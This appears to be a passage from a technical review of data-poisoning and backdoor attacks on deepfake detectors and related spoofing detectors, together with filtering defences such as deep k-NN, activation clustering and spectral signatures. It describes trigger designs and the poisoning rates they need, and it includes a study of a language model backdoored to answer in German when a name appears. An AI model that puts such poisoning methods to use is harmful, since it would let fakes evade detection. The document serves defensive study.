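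A neural network is more flexible than this midpoint rule. Suppose the planted samples have a spread of 1 around their centre, and the detector can classify several separate regions as real. With poison centred on 6, the ideal detector's main boundary is almost unchanged, at 1.47, but the detector also classifies everything above about 5.3 as real. It misses 7.4% of ordinary fakes, hardly more than before. With poison centred on 2.5, it misses 7.1%. Accuracy on ordinary test data would show little sign of the poisoning in either case, but with the poison centred on 6, any fake that the attacker can place near that score passes as real.

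With flexible detectors, then, the defender should worry more about small areas where the classification has flipped than about a general shift of the boundary. Whether an area flips depends on whether the planted samples there outnumber the correctly labelled ones, and a few may be enough where training data is sparse.

### Feature collision

A feature collision attack is meant to create such an area around one chosen fake, called the target, without any wrong labels. Murphy's 2024 University of Edinburgh dissertation, *Investigating Robustness of Deepfake Detectors under Feature Collision Data Poisoning Attacks*, describes Poison Frogs (Shafahi et al., 2018) as the first published attack of this kind. The attacker very slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph of a real face so that the feature network turns it into almost the same list of numbers as the target. A reviewer sees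 a genuine face and correctly labels it "real". Training then moves the boundary so that this sample falls on the "real" side, and the target, which lies next to it, may end up there too without the attacker having to alter it.

A planted image of this kind is close to a genuine photograph in pixels but close to a fake in feature space. In one of Murphy's examples, altering a frame cut its distance from the target in feature space from 1,750 units to 170 and added only faint noise around the face. Inspecting images one by one is therefore a poor way to find planted samples, and outlier scores calculated in feature space are more likely to work.

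Two later attacks, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target with several planted samples instead of placing each one as close to it as possible. A linear classifier gives a point that lies between several others a weighted average of their scores, so if all the surrounding points score as real, the target must too. Bullseye Polytope also centres the target among them. Murphy notes that both attacks take much more computation than Poison Frogs, up to several days on large networks.

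All three attacks depend on the feature network staying roughly as it was when the attacker prepared the images. If the developer trains every layer, the features computed for each image change, and a planted image that was close to the target in feature space may end up among the ordinary real faces.

Murphy tested Poison Frogs on three detectors trained on FaceForensics++: Xception on whole frames, Xception on face crops, and the smaller MesoInception-4 on face crops. With all layers trained, their clean accuracies were 84%, 95% and 85%. The targets were fakes, and the planted images were altered real frames. Murphy first planted 20 images, then 50, against the whole-frame detector. Later experiments used 50 images that had to lie within a set distance of the target. Murphy repeated each experiment eight times and measured how much the detector's probability of "real" for the target changed.

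| Detector | Layers trained | Planted images | Probability of "real" before | Change | Standard error | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, whole frames | All | 20 | 0.0005 | +0.0057 | 0.0054 | 1.1 |
| Xception, whole frames | All | 50 | 0.0002 | +0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| Xception, whole frames | All | 50, closer | 0.0046 | −0.0046 | 0.0043 | −1.1 |
| Xception, face crops | All | 50, closer | 0.0005 | +0.0010 | 0.0009 | 1.1 |
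| MesoInception-4, face crops | All | 50, closer | 0.0050 | +0.0011 | 0.0009 | 1.2 |
| Xception, whole frames | Last only | 50, closer | 0.510 | +0.026 | 0.030 | 0.9 |
| Xception, face crops | Last only | 50, closer | 0.312 | +0.063 | 0.033 | 1.9 |

With all layers trained, the attack had no significant effect. The average probabilities after poisoning were so low that none of the 40 targets could have crossed 0.5. Across the five experiments combined, a true success rate above about 7% is unlikely.

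This is good evidence against attacks of that size, but 50 images were about 0.003% of Murphy's training frames. Murphy notes that other studies often poison between 0.1% and 30% of the training set. Murphy also expects Bullseye Polytope to do better when all layers are trained, but did not test this.

Murphy concludes that detectors with only the last layer trained "definitely are vulnerable", but the standard errors don't support that. With eight repeats, a change has to be about 2.4 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the larger of the two changes is 1.9 times its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.14. The change would just be significant in a one-sided test, which counts only increases, but its ratio was the largest of seven experiments, and one borderline result in seven is not very surprising.

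Another weakness of the comparison is that Murphy compared eight poisoned detectors with a single clean one, and the standard errors do not fully capture this. If that clean detector gave unusually low probabilities of "real", all eight changes would look too large. Retraining it several times would have shown how much these probabilities vary without any poison.

The detectors in the last-layer experiments were also weak. Their accuracies were 54% and 73%, while always answering "fake" would have scored about 79%, the share of test frames that were fake. Murphy's training discouraged that answer by giving real frames four times the weight. Before any poisoning, the whole-frame detector already gave its targets an average probability of 0.51 of being real. For the face-crop detector, that average rose from 0.31 to 0.37 after poisoning, so the average target still counted as fake.

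Frozen features may still be vulnerable to feature collision. GenD keeps nearly all of a public network frozen, so an attacker could calculate approximate feature positions in advance. It is also much more accurate than Murphy's last-layer detectors, so its classifier would fit the planted samples well. Murphy recommends testing accurate detectors of this kind next. Until someone does, a developer who uses a public frozen network should treat feature collision as plausible but unproven.

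### A whole generator labelled "real"

An attacker can also mislabel a kind of sample that has no correctly labeled examples in the training set, so that no correct labels counteract the wrong ones. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) call this a latent-class attack in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker adds samples from a class outside the classifier's intended set and labels them all as one class within it. The classifier then learns the added class as a variety of the intended one. The attack needs no trigger, because the classifier misclassifies any new sample from the added class.

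Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ten classes from a similar set called TinyImageNet. They hid one class at a time and relabelled all its training images as one of the other nine, which gave 90 poisoned models per dataset. The models gave new images of the hidden class the attacker's label 93.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on the known classes fell only from 93.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 72.6% on TinyImageNet, so accuracy on a test set without the hidden class would look almost normal.

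These experiments used very large amounts of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the relabelled images made up a tenth of the training set and half of the class they joined. The experiments do not show how few samples would be enough.

The analogue for deepfakes is a new generator whose output enters the training set only under the label "real". A hostile supplier or a scraping accident could cause this. In the earlier formula, the flip rate is close to 100% for this generator and zero for all others. Flipping labels at a rate below one half is harmless when the rate is equal across the whole dataset, but that result doesn't apply here because the new generator's fakes have no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

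No published study appears to have tested this attack on a deepfake detector. Russell flipped labels on fakes with one source face rather than on a whole generator's output. The master's thesis *Defending deepfake detector against data poisoning attacks* presents a model that recognises mislabelled fakes, including types absent from its training data. It tests the model as a filter but does not measure how much mislabelling one generator's fakes harms the detector.

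The results on ordinary photographs may not apply directly to deepfakes. A hidden class of cats has little in common with the known class "ship", whereas a new generator's fakes may share traces with older fakes that the training set labels correctly. Those shared traces would make the detector more likely to label the new fakes "fake". But the new fakes also resemble real faces, and the attacker wants them labelled "real".

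How much harm the poison can do also depends on how well the detector would have done without it. Cao and Gong's detectors already missed most fakes from unfamiliar methods, so labelling a new generator's fakes "real" could hardly have made them much worse. TwinD ranks fakes from unseen generators well, so wrong labels could harm it more. Measuring the effect would take three versions of the same detector: one trained without the new generator, one with its fakes correctly labelled, and one with them labelled "real". The difference between the first and third versions would measure the damage from the wrong labels. Comparing the second and third would overstate it. Retraining the third version with 10%, 30% and 60% of the new generator's fakes labelled "real" would show whether the detector follows the ideal rule, with little harm until about half the labels are wrong, or misses fakes in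 proportion to the wrong labels, as Nakkiran and Bansal's network did.

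## Recognising backdoor attacks that tie a hidden pattern to the label "real"

A backdoor works for much the same reason as mislabelling all of a generator's output. Hardly any legitimate samples contain the trigger, so the detector learns about it almost entirely from the attacker's samples.

Cao and Gong put their small chessboard, roughly 9 by 9 pixels in a crop of 299 by 299, on a random 5% of the faces in their largest training set and labelled them all "real". About half of those faces were already real, so only about 23,000 labels were wrong. The clean detector still caught nearly all test fakes with the chessboard added, while the poisoned detector caught none. In their label-flipping experiment, 350,000 wrong labels had lowered the detector's accuracy by only seven points.

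### Why a few samples are enough

A simple model shows where this efficiency comes from. Suppose the detector sums up the evidence in a face as a score $g(x)$, which is high for fakes, and subtracts an amount $b$ if the trigger is present. With $s(x) = 1$ for samples with the trigger and 0 for all others, the probability of "fake" is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g(x) - b\,s(x))}}$$

Before any training on the trigger, $b$ is zero. Each training step changes $b$ in proportion to

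$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,s(x_i)=1}\left(F(x_i) - t_i\right)$$

where $t_i$ is 0 for the label "real" and 1 for "fake", as in the cross-entropy loss. The sum contains only samples with the trigger. If they all carry the label "real", every term is positive and $b$ keeps growing until the detector accepts them. Clean samples can't counteract this, because $b$ has no effect on their loss. For the same reason, a large $b$ doesn't change the detector's answers on clean faces. A lower poisoning rate makes $b$ grow more slowly but in the same direction, and training usually lasts for thousands of steps.

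A real network has no separate switch for the trigger, and it needs some minimum number of examples to learn the pattern. Still, the measurements fit the model well. Yuan and colleagues planted backdoors in eight detectors, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by between −1.3 and +1.7 points, rising more often than it fell. Liang and colleagues found that backdoors changed the AUC of Xception and of a self-blending detector by less than one point on FaceForensics++. The AUC of Face X-ray, a detector that learns from blends of two people's faces, changed more, falling by as much as 6.4 points under one attack and rising by 3.1 under another. A good score on a clean test set is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor.

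The formula also explains why clean-label attacks are harder. A fake mislabelled "real" might have $F = 0.95$ and so add 0.95 to the sum, while a correctly labelled real face with the trigger might have $F = 0.05$ and add only 0.05. In a clean-label comparison by Yuan and colleagues, a visible patch on 5% of the images had an ASR of 84% on one detector but only 25% on another. A faint picture laid over the whole face had an ASR of 94 to 99%, possibly because it also covers some of the evidence that the face is real.

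### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean samples to poisoned training data strengthened the backdoor. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training set contained 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network called 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a "7" when they had the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never gave the label "7" to digits without the patch.

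Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, of which the following is a simplified version. The network predicts the wrong label as the sum of two weights: $a$ for the digit's own appearance and $b$ for the patch. The $n_p$ poisoned samples are fitted best if $a + b = 1$ and the $n_c$ clean ones if $a = 0$. A penalty $\lambda$ keeps both weights small, so training minimises

$$n_p(1-a-b)^2 + n_c\,a^2 + \lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

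With 500 poisoned samples, no clean ones and $\lambda = 50$, both $a$ and $b$ are 0.48. The digit's appearance and the patch have equal weight, so the patch alone moves the output less than halfway to the wrong label. If the digit's appearance is a stronger signal than the patch, $b$ is even lower. Adding 9,000 clean samples lowers $a$ to 0.005 and raises $b$ to 0.90, because only the patch still predicts the label.

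The same thing happened in language models. The team trained one on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists mentioned Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, even though the poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned samples, and with the total held at 30,000 lists, it was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned.

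None of these experiments involved a deepfake detector, but a detector's training set has plenty of the right kind of contrast, since most of its faces lack the trigger. A trial detector trained on one supplier's files alone may therefore look harmless even though those files would create a backdoor in the full training set. Adding more trusted faces in response to a suspicious upload also lowers the poisoning rate but may not weaken the backdoor at all.

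### Label conflict in blending-based detectors

Liang and colleagues use the term "backdoor label conflict" for what happens when a blending-based detector copies a trigger from a real face into the fake made from it. In the formula for $b$, a real face with $F = 0.05$ and the label "real" contributes +0.05, and its blended copy, with $F = 0.95$ and the label "fake", contributes −0.05. The two cancel out, so the detector does not learn to associate the trigger with either label.

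How completely they cancel depends on how well the trigger survives blending. A patch in the corner lies outside the face-shaped mask, so it looks exactly the same under both labels. A pattern on the face changes slightly in colour, sharpness and position, so the detector may learn to tell the original from the altered version.

Liang and colleagues propose an attack that uses this difference. Their trigger is a fine pattern that looks as different as possible when shifted by a few pixels. The unshifted version appears only with the label "real" and the shifted version only with "fake", so the conflict mostly disappears. They restrict the pattern to the face region and make it fainter on dark pixels.

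They poisoned 10% of the videos in FaceForensics++ and compared their trigger with earlier ones on Xception, which learns from supplied fakes, and on SBI, Shiohara and Yamasaki's self-blending detector. The first three columns of results show the BD-AUC, where 50% means the trigger has no effect.

| Trigger | Xception, FaceForensics++ | SBI, FaceForensics++ | SBI, Celeb-DF | Images that viewers flagged |
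|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 62.3% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 65% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 99.7% | 68.1% | 87.4% | 82% |
| Hidden message, different for each image | 88.8% | 51.1% | 78.4% | 50% |
| Wave pattern | 99.6% | 61.2% | 71.7% | 88% |
| Label-consistent attack | 99.97% | 61.6% | 85.4% | 80% |
| Shift-sensitive pattern | 99.7% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 37% |

On FaceForensics++, the label conflict protected SBI well against the earlier triggers, which reached only 48 to 68%. The protection was much weaker on Celeb-DF, where two of those triggers exceeded 85% even though the detector and its training data were the same. A blending-based detector used as a second opinion may therefore be vulnerable even to old attacks.

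BD-AUC only compares rankings, but Liang and colleagues also report SBI's average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Fakes averaged 56 without the trigger and 16 with it. At a threshold near 50, most triggered fakes would probably pass as real.

The last column comes from a study in which 74 participants looked at fakes carrying the different triggers and said whether they saw signs of manipulation. The shift-sensitive pattern drew the fewest such reports, but 37% of images is still a lot for a trigger meant to be hidden. The study is a limited guide to screening for two reasons. The paper gives no rate for the same fakes without a trigger, so some viewers may have noticed the deepfake itself. Also, a reviewer of training data would see the trigger on real faces, where nothing else looks wrong. Yuan and colleagues, who later reproduced the attack, describe a visible mesh on the images.

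Compression weakens this trigger somewhat. Saving the test images as JPEGs at quality 50 lowered the BD-AUC on SBI from 84.5% to 78.4%, but it also lowered the detector's ordinary AUC from about 92% to 87%. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on either.

### Triggers that need a secret passcode

The triggers described so far are either fixed patterns or generated by a program that anyone with a copy can run. The trigger used by Yuan and colleagues depends on both the face and a secret 100-bit passcode, so the pattern differs from image to image. Someone who had the trigger program but not the passcode couldn't activate the backdoor.

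The main experiments used 20,000 images from FaceForensics++, half of them real and half fake. The attacks targeted four general image networks and four specialised deepfake detectors. With the correct passcode, the attack success rate was 99 to 100% for the dirty-label attack and 90 to 98% for the clean-label attack. With a wrong passcode, the highest rates were 2.2% and 8.5%, respectively.

The two results measure different harms. In the dirty-label experiment, the team put the trigger on real faces and labelled them "fake", the reverse of what Cao and Gong did. Its ASR is the share of genuine faces with the trigger that the detector rejected. An attacker could use such a backdoor to discredit an authentic recording, but not to get a fake past the detector. Only the clean-label experiment ties the trigger to the label "real", so 90 to 98% is the relevant figure for deepfakes that evade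 detection.

Yuan and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, or 1,000 of the 20,000 images, but this leaves out the auxiliary images that make the passcode work. The team put triggers with ten wrong passcodes on half of one class, about 5,000 images, and kept the correct labels. These images provide the same kind of contrast as the clean digits in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training the detector to ignore the general traces of the trigger program and react only to the correct passcode. Counting them raises the share of altered images to about 30%. The attack also worked with smaller auxiliary sets, down to a fifth of one class, which lowers that share to roughly 15%.

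A provider who controls a whole dataset could easily alter 30% of it. A single contributor to a crowdsourced dataset usually couldn't, and would have to do without the passcode, but the attack would be almost as effective. In the comparison with older attacks, which have no passcodes, the new trigger had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97% across four detectors at a poisoning rate of 5%, apparently without auxiliary images. The passcode protects the attacker's secret but requires altering about six times as many images, which leaves more of them for a filter to detect.

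Some of the clean-label attack's success may come from the trigger itself rather than the poisoning. The trigger is designed to hide forgery traces from an existing detector, and such a disturbance can also fool a detector trained on clean data. The attack success rate was 96 to 98% with this feature and 84 to 87% without it. But the attack success rate rose steeply as the poisoning rate went from 0 to 5%, so most of the effect must come from the poisoning.

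The cross-dataset results also need care. The clean-label ASR was almost 100% for detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on Celeb-DF. But those detectors were only 56 to 65% accurate on Celeb-DF without any trigger, and detectors that inaccurate often label unfamiliar fakes as real anyway. Detectors both trained and tested on Celeb-DF worked properly, and the ASR was still 90 to 100%, which is much better evidence that the attack carries over to other data.

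The trigger is hard to see. Based on the published signal-to-noise ratios, it changes pixel brightness by an average of about 4 levels out of 255 in the dirty-label version and 8 in the clean-label version. Added noise, compression and cropping had little effect on it. Gaussian blur weakened it, and the strongest setting made it almost useless on the one detector tested, but blur that heavy also damages the picture.

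### Unusual but natural faces as triggers

A trigger can be a facial feature rather than an added pattern. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2023) used features that are rare in ordinary data, such as a very broad smile or a broad smile on a young face. They generated faces with these features and labelled them "real". They also tried a feature found by optimisation, which showed up as rough skin.

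The attack needs contrast data to teach the detector to accept only faces with the trigger. The team therefore generated faces that matched the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and correctly labelled them "fake". Without these faces, the detector tended to accept everything from the attacker's generator, as it would in a cruder attack that mislabels the generator's entire output.

The training set contained 48,000 images, and the poisoning rate was 2.78%, which apparently excludes the contrast images. If there was one for each poisoned face, the attacker supplied about 5.6% of the data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.7% for the broad smile, 99.3% for the smile combined with a young face, and 97.1% for the rough skin. Accuracy on ordinary test images never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The detector was 99.99% accurate before poisoning because its fakes came from two old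 generators. The team also tried Stable Diffusion, a newer text-to-image generator, and reached an ASR of about 97% at a poisoning rate of 3.99%.

Rarity matters because ordinary faces that resemble the trigger can weaken it. With a less extreme smile, many normally generated faces resembled the poisoned ones, and the ASR was only 86.3%. Adding the young face raised the ASR to 95.1%, since few ordinary samples combine both features. In the formula for $b$, correctly labelled fakes with a similar smile contribute negative terms. A training set with many correctly labelled fakes of varied ages and expressions should therefore be harder to attack this way, although the team did not test this directly.

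Natural triggers also survive image changes that destroy a patch. Rotating test images by 10 degrees cut the ASR of a corner patch from 99.8% to 11%, while the natural triggers stayed above 98%. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, cropping to the centre of the image cut the patch's ASR from 100% to zero and hardly affected that of the smiles. These results cast some doubt on how well Cao and Gong's corner patch would work in practice. They added it to finished face crops, but an attacker who uploads whole videos would have to predict where the face extractor will place the corner of each crop.

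In a study with 22 participants, viewers flagged 9 to 14% of the images with natural triggers as poisoned, compared with 61% of those with a patch and 2% of clean images. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 44, so the natural triggers were flagged 4 to 6 times each, and the least noticed older trigger, a slight warping of the image, 3 times. These counts are too close to show which is harder to notice, but there is little doubt that people notice a patch far more often than a natural trigger such as a smile.

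Inspecting images one by one is unlikely to expose this attack, because each image looks like an acceptable portrait. Comparing sources may work better. Han and colleagues estimated smile size from the share of the face taken up by the mouth, which was below 2.5% for most faces in their dataset. A developer can estimate smile size in the same way, along with age, for the "real" faces from each contributor, and trace the origin of a contributor's files if far too many have extreme values. Deleting all such faces would be a mistake, because it would also remove real children who smile broadly.

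### Fainter triggers and selected samples

In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to create a backdoor with fewer poisoned images. Their trigger changes no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, and they optimised it to exploit weaknesses of an existing detector. They chose which images to poison over ten rounds of trial training, replacing the samples that contributed least to the backdoor. The useful samples were those that the network repeatedly learned and forgot.

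The training set had about 47,500 images from FaceForensics++. The team poisoned 0.5 to 2% of them (roughly 240 to 950 images) in the dirty-label experiments and ten times as many in the clean-label ones. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed close to that of the clean detector. The team reports an ASR of 100% against "extensively employed deepfake detectors", but tested only one network, SE-ResNeXt. Selecting which samples to poison raised the ASR of an older trigger by about 2 to 5 percentage points in the dirty-label case, so most of an attack's strength comes from the trigger. As with the passcode trigger, some of the success might come from a disturbance that would also fool a clean detector.

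Because this trigger is the same in every image, the developer can look for it by averaging the fine detail of many images from one source, even though nobody will see a change of 2 brightness levels in a single picture. Averaging cancels out most of what differs between the images and leaves whatever they share. If the fine detail varies by about 5 levels from image to image, averaging 240 images reduces this variation to about 0.3, well below the trigger's 2. The images must be aligned and mostly poisoned for this to work. Compression and resizing also leave shared patterns, so the average is only informative when compared with averages from other sources that went through the same processing. The method would probably fail against triggers that adapt to each face, like those of Yuan and colleagues.

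### Evidence from face and voice anti-spoofing

In face anti-spoofing, a task related to deepfake detection, a model decides whether a camera is pointed at a live person or at a printed photo or screen. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried to make such models accept one particular spoof. They embedded facial features of that spoof image into photographs of live people, which looked almost unchanged and kept their correct label "live". The spoof itself is the trigger, which makes the attack similar to feature collision.

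The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. On the SiW dataset, the ASR reached 100% only when the team replaced 50 to 60% of the images, presumably of the live images, since the attack alters only those. On OULU-NPU, replacing 80% gave an ASR of only 43%. Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the average error rate hardly changed in the first case with a 100% ASR, but their table shows it rising from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a developer would probably notice. In the other case with a 100% ASR, it fell slightly, from 2.6% to 2.0%. The embedded features came from a face recognition model, and an anti-spoofing model may make little use of them, which could explain why the attack is inefficient. The results are a poor guide to deepfake detectors, for which other triggers work at a tenth of the poisoning rate or less.

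Audio has received less attention. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which covers 86 studies, describes poisoning in audio as underexplored and lacking standard benchmarks or threat models. The closest experiments concern speaker recognition, in which a model identifies who is speaking. A voice anti-spoofing detector instead classifies a voice as either live or fake (synthetic or replayed). There seems to be no published backdoor attack on such a detector.

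Even so, the speaker recognition attacks suggest what an audio trigger might look like. In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) studied a trigger that raises the pitch of the voice and adds a high-frequency signal to mask the change. With 5% of the recordings poisoned, the attack success rate was 95%. The trigger leaves unusual energy at high frequencies, and checking for that energy cut the rate to 5–15%. Earlier attacks on speech systems used ultrasonic pulses, altered the phase of the signal, or stretched and compressed the rhythm of speech. Ultrasonic triggers are the easiest to exclude, because many microphones can't record them and resampling a file to 16 kHz removes everything above 8 kHz. Rhythm changes are harder to exclude because natural speech varies so much.

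Synthetic speech can also be the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) tested this on models that classify the emotion in a voice. The attack success rate rose with the poisoning ratio, but at high ratios clean accuracy fell noticeably, which made the attack easier to discover. The main results are for a ratio of 0.6, far above the rates that work for images. Against a detector of synthetic speech, the same attack would mean labelling synthetic voices "real", and correctly labelled synthetic voices elsewhere in the training set would counteract it.

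### Attacks, altered shares and signs in the data

The shares below include auxiliary images where the papers give enough detail to count them.

| Attack | Detector | Altered share | Result | Signs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard patch, all labelled "real" (Cao and Gong) | Xception | 5% of faces | Detection of triggered fakes falls to 0 | The same small grid in the corner of each poisoned face |
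| Shift-sensitive pattern, clean-label (Liang and colleagues) | SBI | 10% of real videos | BD-AUC 84.5% | A faint mesh on the face |
| Passcode trigger on real faces labelled "fake" (Yuan and colleagues) | Eight detectors | 5%, or about 30% with auxiliary images | ASR 99–100%, but it makes real faces count as fake | Wrong labels; hardly visible changes that differ between images |
| Passcode trigger, clean-label (Yuan and colleagues) | Eight detectors | 5%, or about 30% with auxiliary images | ASR 90–98% | Faint changes to real faces and to about half of the fakes |
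| Broad smile on a young face, labelled "real" (Han and colleagues) | EfficientNet-B3 | 2.78%, plus contrast images | ASR 99.3% | Too many "real" faces with rare features from one source |
| Optimised faint pattern (Sun and colleagues) | SE-ResNeXt | 0.5–2% dirty-label, 5–20% clean-label | ASR up to 100% | Nothing visible in one image; a shared pattern may appear in an average |
| Features of one spoof image in live faces (Iwamatsu and colleagues) | Two face anti-spoofing models | 50–80%, presumably of live images | ASR 100% on SiW, at most 43% on OULU-NPU | Slight changes around the eyes and mouth |
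| Raised pitch and masking signal (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Speaker recognition | 5% of recordings | ASR 95% | Unusual energy at high frequencies |

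## Finding poisoned samples by their position in feature space

Many poisoned images look normal to a reviewer, but the attack works only if the detector responds to something in them, so the detector's features may separate them from the other samples. The filters in this section look for that separation using only the training set and a feature network, without a verified set. They assume either that poisoned samples lie off the data manifold, far from legitimate samples, or that they form their own cluster within their labeled class.

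### Distances and neighbours

Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of sample $i$, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of all samples with the same label. The simplest outlier score is the distance from $h_i$ to $\mu$. The Mahalanobis distance also takes the spread of the class into account:

$$d_i^2 = (h_i-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_i-\mu)$$

A deviation counts more in a direction where the class varies little. A third score is the distance from $h_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large for isolated samples.

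Deep k-NN compares labels instead of distances. Peri, Gupta and colleagues designed it in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) for feature collision, where a real face lies among fakes in feature space. The filter finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sample and removes the sample if its label is not the most common one among them. Poisoned samples can outnumber legitimate ones among the neighbours if $k$ is too small, so $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisoned samples.

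Peri and colleagues tested the deep k-NN filter on CIFAR-10, using features from networks trained on clean data. In 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 poisoned images each, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Removing the 1% of images farthest from their class mean caught only 395 of the 800. In 102 Convex Polytope attacks, each with 5 poisoned images among 500, deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images but also 4.3% of the clean ones, or about 21 per attack.

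Deep k-NN did much worse in a recent test. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN found 34 to 115 of them for feature collision, 65 to 219 for Bullseye Polytope and 19 to 56 for Gradient Matching, an attack that does not try to place the poison near its target. In each case it also removed about 187 legitimate images. It found more poison when the attacker could change the pixels more, probably because those images ended up closer to the target.

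The attacks nevertheless succeeded far less often after filtering. With the smallest pixel changes, the success rate of Gradient Matching fell from 75% to 10%, although the filter had found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 205 of 50,000 images does not easily explain this drop. Something else in the training probably differed, and that difference may also have weakened the attack.

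Deep k-NN needs two changes before it can work on deepfake data. The first is to average the features of each video or ignore neighbours from the same source. Otherwise, a frame's nearest neighbours are mostly frames from the same video, and if the whole video has the wrong label, their labels all agree and the method misses the error.

The second change is to use a much smaller $k$, which a detector needs because it has only two classes. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the size of the largest class, based on data with ten classes. With two classes of $N$ samples each, a $k$ of $2N-1$ includes all the other samples in the dataset. Every sample then has $N-1$ neighbours with its own label and $N$ with the other, so the filter removes everything. If one class is smaller, Peri and colleagues recommend duplicating its samples until the classes are equal.

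### Splitting each class into two clusters

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a direct search for a poisoned cluster. The researchers train a network on the suspect data and group the outputs of its last hidden layer by label. They reduce each class's outputs to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which minimises the squared distances between the points and their cluster centres.

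K-means always returns two clusters, so the filter needs a way to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned classes usually split into the poison and the rest. A very small cluster is therefore suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let $a$ be the average distance to the samples in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the other. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and a high value means that the clusters are well separated.
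- **Reclassification.** A new network, trained without the suspect cluster, classifies its samples. The cluster counts as poison if some other label is more common than the one its samples carry.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering separated the poisoned data from the clean data with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so the method needed the trained features. It also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. Reclassification gave the right answer every time, but the silhouette scores of clean classes (0.07 to 0.11) overlapped with those of poisoned ones (0.09 to 0.33).

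Later results were worse. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without such triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers.

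Reclassification is also a poor fit for deepfake detectors. A network trained without a cluster of clean-label poison will still classify those real faces as real, so the test misses the poison. The test may also flag correctly labelled fakes from a new generator, because a detector trained without them may classify them as real. Cao and Gong's detectors classified most fakes from unfamiliar methods as real.

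### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the direction in which a class varies most. Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the feature vectors of all samples with one label.
2. Subtract their mean $\mu$ and find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance.
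3. Give each sample the score
$$\tau_i = \big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected.
5. Repeat for every label and retrain the network from scratch.

If a share $p$ of the class is poisoned and these samples are shifted by a distance $d$ from the rest, the shift adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in its direction. A large enough shift makes this the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if $d^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/p$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. For 5% poison and $\sigma = 1$, the guarantee requires a shift of at least about 11, though the filter can also work with smaller shifts.

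In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to one class. One round of filtering left at most 57 of the 250 and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the attack rarely succeeded, and its success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate on a clean network. The filter also removed all the poison from a merged class of cats and dogs. Because the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, allowing for 250 poisoned images means removing 375 images from every class, which is 7.5% of each clean class.

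Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it when several parties train one model together.

### The unusual camera

The filter fails when a legitimate group adds more variance than the poison does. Suppose a "real" class has 1,000 samples. Fifty are poisoned and shifted by 5 in one direction. Another 100 are genuine images from an unusual camera, shifted by 6 in a perpendicular direction. Apart from these shifts, the variance is 1 in every direction.

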